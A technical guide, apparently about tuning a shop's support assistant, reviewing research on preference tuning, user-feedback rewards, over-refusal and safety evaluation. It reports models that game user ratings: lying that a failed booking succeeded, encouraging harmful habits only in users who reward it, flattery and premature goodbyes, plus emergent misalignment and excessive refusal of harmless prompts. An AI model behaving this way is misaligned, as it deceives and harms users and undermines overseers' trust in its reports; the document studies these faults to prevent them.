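Thousands of people see the same ad, so its click-through rate averages out their moods and tastes. A support team would struggle to get as clear a signal, because usually only one customer sees a given reply.

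### Meta's feed-request system

A specific request is a more direct signal of what a user wants than a click. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that lets people request changes to their feed, such as more posts from close friends or less clickbait. The system keeps a written profile of each person's requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scores each post in a list against that profile. The system then removes posts with low scores and reorders the rest.

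For SFT, several large open models voted on whether each post matched the profile. These LLM judges agreed with human labels 96% of the time. The team saved the scarcer user feedback, such as taps on "Show Less" and dismissed posts, for DPO. These actions determined which output was chosen and which was rejected, and the judges supplied pairs where no user had reacted. Meta regularly repeats the DPO run to include new feedback.

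The table compares the stages on a test set labelled by the judges.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with examples in its prompt | 83.8% | 47.1% | 60.2% |
| After SFT | 98.2% | 78.2% | 74.9% |
| After SFT and DPO | 98.9% | 79.2% | 79.4% |

Precision is the share of the model's claimed matches that were real, and recall is the share of real matches that it found. Accuracy is a poor guide because matches are rare. The two trained models' scores imply that only about 3% or 4% of posts matched, so a model that rejected every post would be about 96% accurate. DPO mainly improved recall, by about 4.5 points.

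Part of that gain may only be closer agreement with the judges, because they labelled both the test set and some of the DPO data. On a separate set of 1,029 examples with human labels, the final model had a recall of 74.7% and a precision of 75.6%. An untuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had a recall of 49.4%, so tuning the small model was worthwhile. But the researchers give no result for SFT alone on this set, so these results don't show how much DPO contributed.

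Meta also compared the whole system with the existing feed in a live trial lasting several months. Dislikes fell by 2.7% and dismissals by 1.7%. Neither figure improved significantly when users got only the new feedback buttons, so the improvement came from the changes to the feed itself. No group got the SFT model without DPO, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. *Progressive Alignment of Recommender Foundation Model through Multi-Phase Post-Training* (2026) compares SFT with and without DPO in a one-month live trial on a Korean webcomic platform. DPO on readers' observed behaviour brought gains beyond those of SFT, although the model recommends comics and doesn't write text for readers.

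### Hearts, thumbs and longer chats

Two other Meta projects tested conversational models on real users. Their models had 70 billion parameters, far more than the shop's, but their problems came mostly from the user signals used for training.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply from Meta's AI assistant. They chose hearts because they are clearly positive, correlated with whether new users were still active in their second week, and common enough to train on, though only about one reply in 1,000 got one. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of three models, which differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts.

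| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

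People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts began writing goodbyes to people who hadn't finished, sometimes in every reply. Both models trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. With the other, version 12, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, even though a reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's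 70.7% of the time. The team now aims to keep this win rate below 65%, because a higher one suggests over-optimization.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They judged neither prediction safe to use directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users tend to rate final answers but not clarifying questions, so the thumbs-up model gave long answers higher scores than questions. Thumbs-up reactions also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The team now uses these predictions only to help rank candidate replies for SFT.

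The shop has the same reason for caution. "Which of your two orders do you mean?" may be the right reply, but few customers would give it a thumbs-up. Longer conversations aren't a good goal either, since a customer with a broken kettle would rather send two messages than ten.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

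The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI doesn't report an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

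Before OpenAI released the update, most offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a randomized comparison of two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later described this as the wrong decision. Approval ratings are a poor test for sycophancy because users often approve of sycophantic answers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results are good.

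In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The timing of feedback matters in customer support too. A customer who wrongly insists that the return window is 90 days may give a thumbs-up when the assistant agrees, then complain a month later when the warehouse rejects the return.

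### When a few users reward manipulation

A few months before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse behaviour in simulations with small models. The simulations mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO, and collected new conversations.

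One of the simulations closely resembles the shop's situation. The assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users gave low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The shop's assistant learned to make false refund claims from staff conversations, but ratings alone could have taught it the same fault.

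In another simulation, users asked for help with problems such as drug use or gambling. Only 2% of them gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The model learned to recognize these users from background information in the prompt and encouraged their habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could do this even when the background didn't describe them as gullible. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained on user ratings.

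The remedies were unreliable:

- **Adding safety data.** Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets.
- **Filtering with an LLM judge.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking simulation, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

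Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the model's scores were the same as before. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm in place, so a team that relied on these benchmarks would have thought the remedy had worked.

The experiments show what can happen, but not how often it would happen in a real product. The booking tool failed every time, for example, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. Later evidence from real users supports part of the finding. Heart reactions rewarded early goodbyes, thumbs-up reactions rewarded flattery at the end of chats, and ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. None of the three accounts reports testing whether the model treated more vulnerable users differently, so they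 neither confirm nor rule out that part of the finding.

### Choosing signals for the shop

A signal is more useful if it arrives after the customer has found out whether the answer was right. A thumbs-up for "I've refunded your $49" usually comes before the customer has checked their bank account. Suppose 60% of the ratings for that false claim are positive, compared with 40% for "I've opened a refund request". Training on those ratings would bring back the fault that the shop worked to remove. These are some of the signals the shop could collect:

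| Signal | What it could reward by mistake | Safer use |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | False promises, agreement, friendly goodbyes | Finding replies for staff to review |
| Thumbs-down | Giving in to customers who are wrong | Finding faults for staff to correct |
| Customer stops writing | Making customers give up | None without a follow-up |
| No new message about the same problem within two weeks | Discouraging customers from writing | Comparing two versions in a trial |
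| Staff accept the assistant's ticket unchanged | Opening only easy tickets | Training the assistant to write tickets |

It also matters who gives the signal. Every view of an ad counts toward its click-through rate, but only a few customers rate a support reply. If the shop's customers reacted as rarely as Meta's users left hearts, 10,000 replies would get about ten reactions. Customers who have just been denied a refund may also be more likely to leave a rating than those who got a delivery date. These few ratings would change the replies that every customer gets, whereas a person's requests in Meta's feed system directly shape that person's own feed. The team should check results separately for groups such as new customers and people disputing a charge, because an overall average can hide harm to a small group.

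A behavioural reward also needs limits that a high rating can't override. Suppose the shop adds a helpfulness score to 0.3 times a rating score. A reply that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for ratings gets a total of 0.87, which beats the 0.86 for a reply that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for ratings. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. For refunds, a program can check each claim against the order record and reject any reply that contains a false one, whatever the reply's rating. Staff still have to read the replies that pass, because the booking experiment showed that a filter can lead a model to a subtler fault.

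The shop can also use its chat logs, but it shouldn't run SFT on all of them. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), SFT on the assistant's replies in a public set of logged conversations made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 substantially worse on every benchmark, probably because some of the replies came from older, weaker models. The paper's own method learns from what users write next. A message such as "You told me it was refunded, but nothing has arrived" shows which reply was wrong and why. Staff can correct that reply and add the two versions to the shop's preference pairs.

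A randomized trial can test whether the retrained model solves more problems. If 30% of customers currently write again about the same problem, the shop needs about 3,500 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27%.

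## Does preference tuning make a small model safer, and how can a team check?

Preference tuning can make a small model safer if the preference pairs cover both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar. In recent experiments, SFT accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers, while DPO mainly changed how often models refused harmless requests, and not always for the better. Both DPO on general chat data and a team's own SFT can remove refusals that a model has already learned. A team can only find out by testing each new version against the SFT model, on both ordinary messages and safety prompts.

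### Pairs for harmful requests and their look-alikes

The basic safety pair has a harmful request as its prompt, such as how to get an order past the shop's payment checks with a stolen card. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer contains the harmful content. The look-alike pair has a harmless prompt that resembles the harmful one, so the chosen answer helps and the rejected answer refuses. For example, if a customer writes that someone has used their stolen card in the shop, the chosen answer explains how to report it and the rejected answer refuses to discuss stolen cards.

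Without harmless look-alikes in the training data, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. Suppose training raises the DPO margin of refusing over helping from 0 to 2 on every prompt. The loss on a harmful request falls from 0.69 to 0.13. But on its look-alike, where helping is the preferred response, the margin becomes −2 and the loss rises to 2.13, so the total loss for the two pairs rises from 1.39 to 2.25. The model can lower both losses only by telling the two requests apart.

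*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports the same problem with SFT in five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. When trained on refusals alone, three models were refusing over 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two by the thirtieth. Adding helpful examples made the models selective again. The best version of each model refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. Four of these were trained on a mix with 5% refusals, but the fifth model, Fanar, needed 20%. Even with these mixes, three models refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as before training.

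A team can write look-alikes by changing a few words of a harmful request. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a language model replace the words that made a prompt harmful with labelled slots, then fill the slots with harmless words. "How do I pay with a card I stole?" becomes "How do I pay with a gift card I won?" The assistant can safely answer some of the resulting prompts in full, but others need a partial answer. If a theft victim asks where the thief's order went, for example, the assistant should help report the theft but not give out a delivery address.

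People should check the labels. When safety experts reviewed a sample of these prompts, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because they thought a softened request was still harmful.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company trained three small models, with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, by repeating five steps:

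1. Collect safety data, from public datasets and from faults found in earlier rounds.
2. Mix it with the ordinary training data, and run SFT and DPO.
3. Run automated tests of safety and general quality, and pick the best candidates.
4. Give the candidates to a red team, whose job is to make the model misbehave.
5. Sort the failures by type and write new data for them.

The red team worked independently of the people who trained the models. Its members played an ordinary user who asks for harmful content directly, and a more skilled one who uses encoded text, published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) or a long conversation that escalates gradually. Software did much of this testing, and people checked and corrected its scores.

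After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This figure covers the whole cycle, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from DPO rather than SFT or the new data. It may also overstate the improvement, because the red team's findings had shaped the training.

Microsoft also reports refusals on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound risky:

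| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft notes that models that refuse more unsafe prompts also tend to refuse more safe ones. But Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium, and it refused only 6 safe prompts while Phi-3-medium refused 31. A team that sees many false refusals shouldn't assume that safety makes them unavoidable.

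### What SFT and DPO each contributed in 2026

Neuwinger and colleagues measured the effects of SFT and DPO separately. They started with models that already followed instructions and fine-tuned them on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts that look harmful, and general instructions. They then ran DPO on pairs of responses sampled from each SFT model. The first two columns below use matched prompts in many languages. OR-Bench is a separate test of over-refusal, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

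| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Look-alikes refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 84.0% |
| After SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 24.8% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.7% | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| After SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 75.6% |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 49.8% | 76.2% |

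SFT removed most of the unsafe answers but made both models refuse many more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. DPO then reversed nearly all of that increase for Llama and about a third of it for Olmo, with little change in unsafe answers. On OR-Bench, however, Olmo's refusals nearly doubled during DPO. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about 20% of OR-Bench prompts really are harmful, which complicates the comparison but can't explain such a large increase. The loss in mathematics came during SFT, and the researchers suspect that their general instruction data partly caused it.

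In Zbib and colleagues' experiments, DPO mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. It lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18.6% to 13.7%, but also lowered its refusals of harmful ones from 92.4% to 89.5%. For Llama 3 8B, it raised both rates, from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless prompts and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones. The training data included both kinds of pair. One possible reason for the weaker result is that the answers came from existing datasets rather than from the models being trained, but neither team tested this.

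Refusal rates also don't measure how well a refusal is written. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that in Hausa, DPO after SFT cut false refusals to 11% while the model still refused every harmful prompt. But a judge rated about 95% of the refusals as low quality, far worse than after SFT alone. The shop wants refusals to include what the assistant can do instead, so staff should read some of them.

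### How a team's own fine-tuning removes safety training

Most teams start from an instruction-tuned model whose developer has already taught it to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning can undo this training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The share of the model's responses to 330 harmful requests that got the worst harm rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further.

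In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger safety losses in newer models after five epochs of training on Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
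| Qwen 2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00005, five times the one OLMo 2 used for SFT, and Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after just 100 examples. A team that tunes more carefully should lose less. The LoRA runs are closer to what the shop would do. The shop's 3,000 conversations fall between the two dataset sizes tested, and between those sizes Llama became much less safe while Qwen hardly changed.

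The damaged models still detected harmful requests. Guo and colleagues examined the internal signals of a fine-tuned Llama layer by layer and found that the signal for refusing still rose, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That would explain why repair takes so few examples. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 ordinary ones.

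Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked less well for Qi and colleagues. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples lowered the share of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, compared with 5.5% for the original model. Adding 1,000 did no better. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a short round of safety training after training on the product data looks worth trying. It also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model can reach 0% by refusing every request.

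### When the training data is itself harmful

Fine-tuning a model on data that is bad in one narrow way can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on code with undisclosed security flaws, its answers on subjects other than code included statements that it was willing to harm people.

Small models seem less prone to this, at least with insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared the effects of training 12 open models on insecure code and on a secure version. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, got worse in both runs. Three more got worse in one run, the smallest with 30 billion parameters. Other data may be riskier, since *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* introduces datasets that produce the effect more consistently.

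The shop's nearest equivalent would be conversations in which agents misled customers to avoid paying refunds. The safest course is to remove those conversations before SFT. Stopping training early also helps. In five of the seven runs where the problem appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier saved copy of the model that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant sign of the problem.

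### Does a later preference stage repair the damage?

Whether preference tuning makes a small model safer depends on what the preference pairs contain. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with SFT that included refusals, then ran DPO on 60,000 general pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points on average. They fell by 24 points in a version trained on safety-related text at the end of pretraining, although both versions had refused about equally often after SFT. These models were pretrained on only about 1% of OLMo 2's usual text, so a fully pretrained model may keep more of its refusals. Still, general pairs mostly reward helpfulness, and a team that uses them without safety pairs should expect somewhat fewer refusals of harmful requests.

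Training on safety preference pairs can repair a model's alignment. In tests on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that DPO restored lost safety best overall among six methods, though it somewhat reduced general ability. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, added a small DPO term to SFT on harmful code. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 classified its own answers, and those it labelled unethical became the rejected answers in the pairs. Its final alignment score was 91 out of 100, compared with 85 without the DPO term. SFT on good answers alone didn't work in that experiment, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples was enough to suppress misalignment.

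Training on pairs in which both answers are refusals can make a model less safe, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiment, so in the shop's pairs for harmful requests, the rejected answer should be one that helps the thief.

### What a filter adds

A filter is a separate classifier that reads the customer's message before the assistant does, or the reply before the customer sees it. Fine-tuning the assistant doesn't change the filter, and the team can update it without retraining anything else.

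If the assistant answers 5% of harmful requests and the filter catches 80% of those answers, only 1% of harmful requests get answered. That assumes the two make unrelated mistakes, but a cleverly worded request may get past both. The filter can also block ordinary messages. If 10 of the shop's 10,000 weekly messages are harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, it would block about 200 ordinary messages a week to catch at most 10 harmful ones. It would be better to send flagged conversations to staff than to block them.

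Evidence from small models is mixed and hard to interpret. Zbib and colleagues added Llama Guard 3, a filter that doesn't officially support Arabic, to their five SFT models. Measured refusals of harmful prompts rose for one model and fell for the other four, in one case from 92.8% to 82.4%. A filter that only blocks can't make a model refuse less, so the drop may reflect how the judge counted the filter's own messages. A team should test the whole system with the filter on and count a block as a refusal.

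### Comparing the tuned model with the SFT model

The baseline should be the SFT model that DPO started from, run with the same prompt, policy text and sampling settings as the DPO model. A comparison with the original open-weight model would mix the effects of SFT with those of DPO.

Both models answer the same held-out customer messages. Staff see the two replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one or call a tie. If an LLM compares the replies, it should see each pair in both orders, and a reply should win only if the LLM picks it both times. The messages must also be fresh. If the team has already used them to choose among eight saved copies of the model, the chosen copy's score is partly luck.

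**Length.** Judges tend to favour longer replies, so the team should check whether the new model wins only when it writes more. Suppose it wins 120 of 200 decided comparisons. In 100 of them its reply was much longer, and it won 72. In the other 100 the lengths were similar, and it won 48. The overall win rate is 60%, but there is no sign of improvement at equal length. With enough data, the team can fit

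P(new model wins) = σ(a + b × d)

where d is the new reply's length minus the old one's, and σ(a) is the estimated win rate at equal length. The team should report both figures, because a longer reply sometimes wins by including a step the customer needs. Length can mislead safety research too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced what looked like instant repair of misaligned models largely to differences in response length in the training data.

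To check the judge, Zbib and colleagues had two people label 300 responses as refusals or not, without seeing the judge's labels. The people agreed with each other 89% of the time, and the judge matched their final labels 88.7% of the time. On Arabic written in Latin letters, the judge was right only 77.5% of the time. The shop should include misspelled, angry and very short messages in its sample.

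Random mistakes by a judge pull the result toward 50%. If the true win rate is w and the judge is right with probability q, the measured rate is

q × w + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

If w is 60% and q is 85%, the result is 57%. Mistakes that favour one style can push the result either way, so staff should look for a pattern in the verdicts they disagree with. Checking a hundred verdicts is enough to notice a serious problem, but an agreement rate of 85% would still have a margin of error of about 7 points.

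### How many comparisons are enough

For a win rate p from n decided comparisons, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A win rate of 60% on 50 messages has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Because that range extends below 50%, the new model might be worse than the old one.

Planning a test takes a second formula, because the team also wants a good chance of noticing a real improvement. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number needed is

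n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Decided comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 57% | about 400 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Ties don't count toward these totals. If staff call a quarter of comparisons equal, getting 780 decided ones takes 1,040 messages. The shop's 200 final messages would leave 150 decided comparisons, enough to detect a true win rate of about 61%. In the table, the noisy judge that turns a 60% win rate into 57% raises the number of comparisons needed from 195 to 400.

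A small team will rarely want to label 780 comparisons by hand to confirm a 55% win rate. It can use an LLM judge it has checked to label most of them, or decide that such a small improvement doesn't matter to customers.

### Regression tests

A new version of a model can win most comparisons and still be worse than the previous version at something that rarely comes up. To check for lost abilities, the team can run regression tests, which are fixed prompts used on every new version.

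| Test | Example for the shop | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is a kettle delivered 34 days ago still returnable? | Compare with the policy and order record |
| Format | Open a ticket with the order number and reason | A program checks every field |
| Harmful requests | Getting a stolen card past the payment checks | Judge, with staff reading every failure |
| Harmless look-alikes | Reporting a stolen card | Judge, with staff reading every refusal |

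The two safety tests need separate scores, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on the first. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives a similar reason for scoring behaviours separately, since models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can differ greatly in what they do wrong. Some of the harmful requests should unfold over several messages. In Microsoft's tests, a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, usually refused direct requests but gave way during longer role-play.

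Zbib and colleagues recommend setting the safety target before training. A team might require the new version to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, then choose the candidate that meets this target with the fewest false refusals. In the tests by Zbib and colleagues, raising the target from 90% to 95% increased the false refusal rate by 8 to 23 percentage points, and one model never reached 95%.

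A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model passes all n prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 prompts and 1% for 300. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and people looking for a weakness will try others.

Both versions answer the same prompts, so the team can count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. If 12 got worse and 4 got better, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The team should read the 12 worse answers even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because one reply that explains how to use a stolen card is reason enough to hold the release.

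### Releasing in stages

Prompts written in advance won't cover everything customers ask, so the new version should reach them gradually:

1. **Shadow running.** The new model drafts replies to real messages, while customers still get the old model's replies. Staff read a random sample and every draft that the filter flags.
2. **Staff approval.** For refunds and stolen cards, the new model's drafts go to human agents, who edit or reject them before anything reaches the customer.
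3. **A small share of customers.** The new model answers 5% of conversations, chosen at random by customer.
4. **Wider release.** The share rises to 25%, then to everyone, with a pause at each step to read complaints and compare results.

How long each stage should last depends on how rare a fault the team wants to catch. A fault that occurs in one reply out of 200 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 600 replies. If the shop handles 2,000 conversations a day, the 5% stage covers 100 of them. That stage should therefore last at least six days, and longer if staff read only some of the replies.

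Before the release starts, the team should write down which failures will stop it, such as any help with card fraud, or more false refund claims than the old model makes. Good customer ratings shouldn't override these rules. The team should keep the old model ready to take over at once, and turn every failure that staff find into a regression test and, once the response is corrected, a preference pair.

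## When is the added effort justified?

Preference tuning is worth its cost when an expensive fault remains after a team has improved its prompt and SFT data, and when staff agree on which replies are better. A DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model can cost a few dollars, but labelling, engineering and testing cost thousands, and the team must repeat some of that work whenever it changes its base model. If a larger model already behaves as the team wants, distillation can often train the smaller model to do the same without preference labels.

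### Memory and GPU time

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. Full fine-tuning typically adds 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for each model being trained, to store a gradient for each parameter, a more precise copy of the parameter, and two running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each step. PPO trains two of its four models, so it needs this extra memory twice.

| Method | Copies of the weights | Weights alone | With gradients and optimizer state |
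|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, full fine-tuning | 4 | 64 GB | 288 GB |
| DPO, full fine-tuning | 2 | 32 GB | 144 GB |
| DPO, full fine-tuning, with stored reference probabilities | 1 | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| DPO with LoRA | 1 | 16 GB | about 17 GB |

The table assumes that all four PPO models have 8 billion parameters. It leaves out the intermediate results of each calculation, which take more memory as the text gets longer. LoRA reduces memory use the most, because an adapter with 40 million parameters needs only about 0.6 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. LoRA also reduces the memory PPO needs. DPO with LoRA fits easily on one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB, while full PPO needs at least four and probably eight.

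Together AI, which rents out GPUs and runs training jobs for customers, charged $3.99 an hour for an H100 in July 2026, or $3.09 with a commitment of about six months, according to Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026). At the higher rate, eight H100s cost about $770 a day, and a team new to PPO will probably pay for some failed runs.

A team can instead pay for DPO by the token. The same price list gives $0.54 per million tokens for DPO with LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters, and $0.48 for SFT. If each of the shop's prompts has 1,000 tokens, each reply has 100, and the service counts the prompt once for each reply, a pair has 2,200 tokens. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes this way of counting for its own billing. One pass through 2,000 pairs would then cost about $2.40, before any minimum charge.

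Hosting can cost far more than training. Together AI charges by the minute to run a tuned model on dedicated hardware, and one H100 running all year costs about $35,000 at the on-demand rate. A team that now pays per token for a shared model should include this cost when considering any kind of fine-tuning. The shop already hosts its SFT model, and DPO doesn't make the model larger, so the hosting bill would stay the same.

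### Staff time and upkeep

If labelling a pair takes three minutes and staff time costs $40 an hour, 5,000 pairs cost $10,000 with one label each and $20,000 with two. One DPO pass over those pairs would cost about $6. The shop plans to use 2,000 pairs, so its first round might cost this much:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for 2,000 pairs | 3 minutes each at $40 an hour | $4,000 |
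| Second labels for 400 pairs | The same | $800 |
| 20 DPO runs | $2.40 each | $48 |
| Engineering | 3 weeks at $100 an hour | $12,000 |
| Final comparison and release checks | 20 hours at $40 an hour | $800 |
| Total | | about $17,600 |

The times and wages are illustrative, but the training runs would remain the smallest cost under almost any plausible assumptions. RLHF could use the same labels, so it would mainly increase the engineering cost. Each extra week spent on the reward model and PPO settings would add $4,000.

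Switching to a new base model brings back some of these costs, because a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Providers can retire hosted models quickly. Thinking Machines published *On-Policy Distillation* in October 2025, and according to a later note on the page, the company's training service had retired both models named in the main experiment by June 2026. A team that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model can choose when to switch, but it will eventually want a better model.

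The shop could reuse its prompts, its tests and most of its chosen replies. The rejected replies would be less useful, because they show the old model's mistakes. If staff relabel 1,000 pairs, an engineer spends a week on training and the team repeats its release checks, the update costs about $6,800. Changes to the return policy cause less trouble, because each prompt includes the policy that applied when staff labelled the pair, which keeps the old pairs consistent.

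To decide whether the work pays, the team can compare its cost with

conversations per year × fall in the fault rate × cost of each fault

Suppose DPO lowers the share of conversations with a serious mistake from 2% to 1%, and each mistake costs $5 in staff time to fix. At 2,000 conversations a day, DPO saves $36,500 a year, while the first round and one update cost $24,400. At 200 a day, it saves only $3,650. The break-even point is about 1,340 conversations a day. The reduction in mistakes should be measured against the best cheaper alternative, because a better prompt might have achieved most of it for almost nothing.

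### Cheaper alternatives

AWS's *Model customization* suggests trying a clearer prompt first when answers are acceptable but need a better tone, format or style, and retrieving documents when the model lacks knowledge. OpenAI, by contrast, lists tone and style among the best uses of DPO. The two recommendations can be compatible, since a team can test a prompt in an afternoon and try DPO if the model ignores it. The shop should begin with "You can't issue refunds. You can open a refund request for staff." If these instructions stop the false claims, the team doesn't need to train anything.

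**More SFT examples** are enough when the model lacks an example of the right behaviour, such as how to answer when an order record is missing. Microsoft recommends starting with SFT for most projects. Even before preference tuning, Google Cloud strongly recommends SFT on the preferred replies, and says one or two epochs are usually sufficient.

**SFT on the best of several samples.** The model writes several replies to each message, a person or program picks a good one, and SFT trains on it. This suits a model that already gets the answer right some of the time. If a share p of its replies are good, the chance that at least one of N samples is good is

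1 − (1 − p)^N

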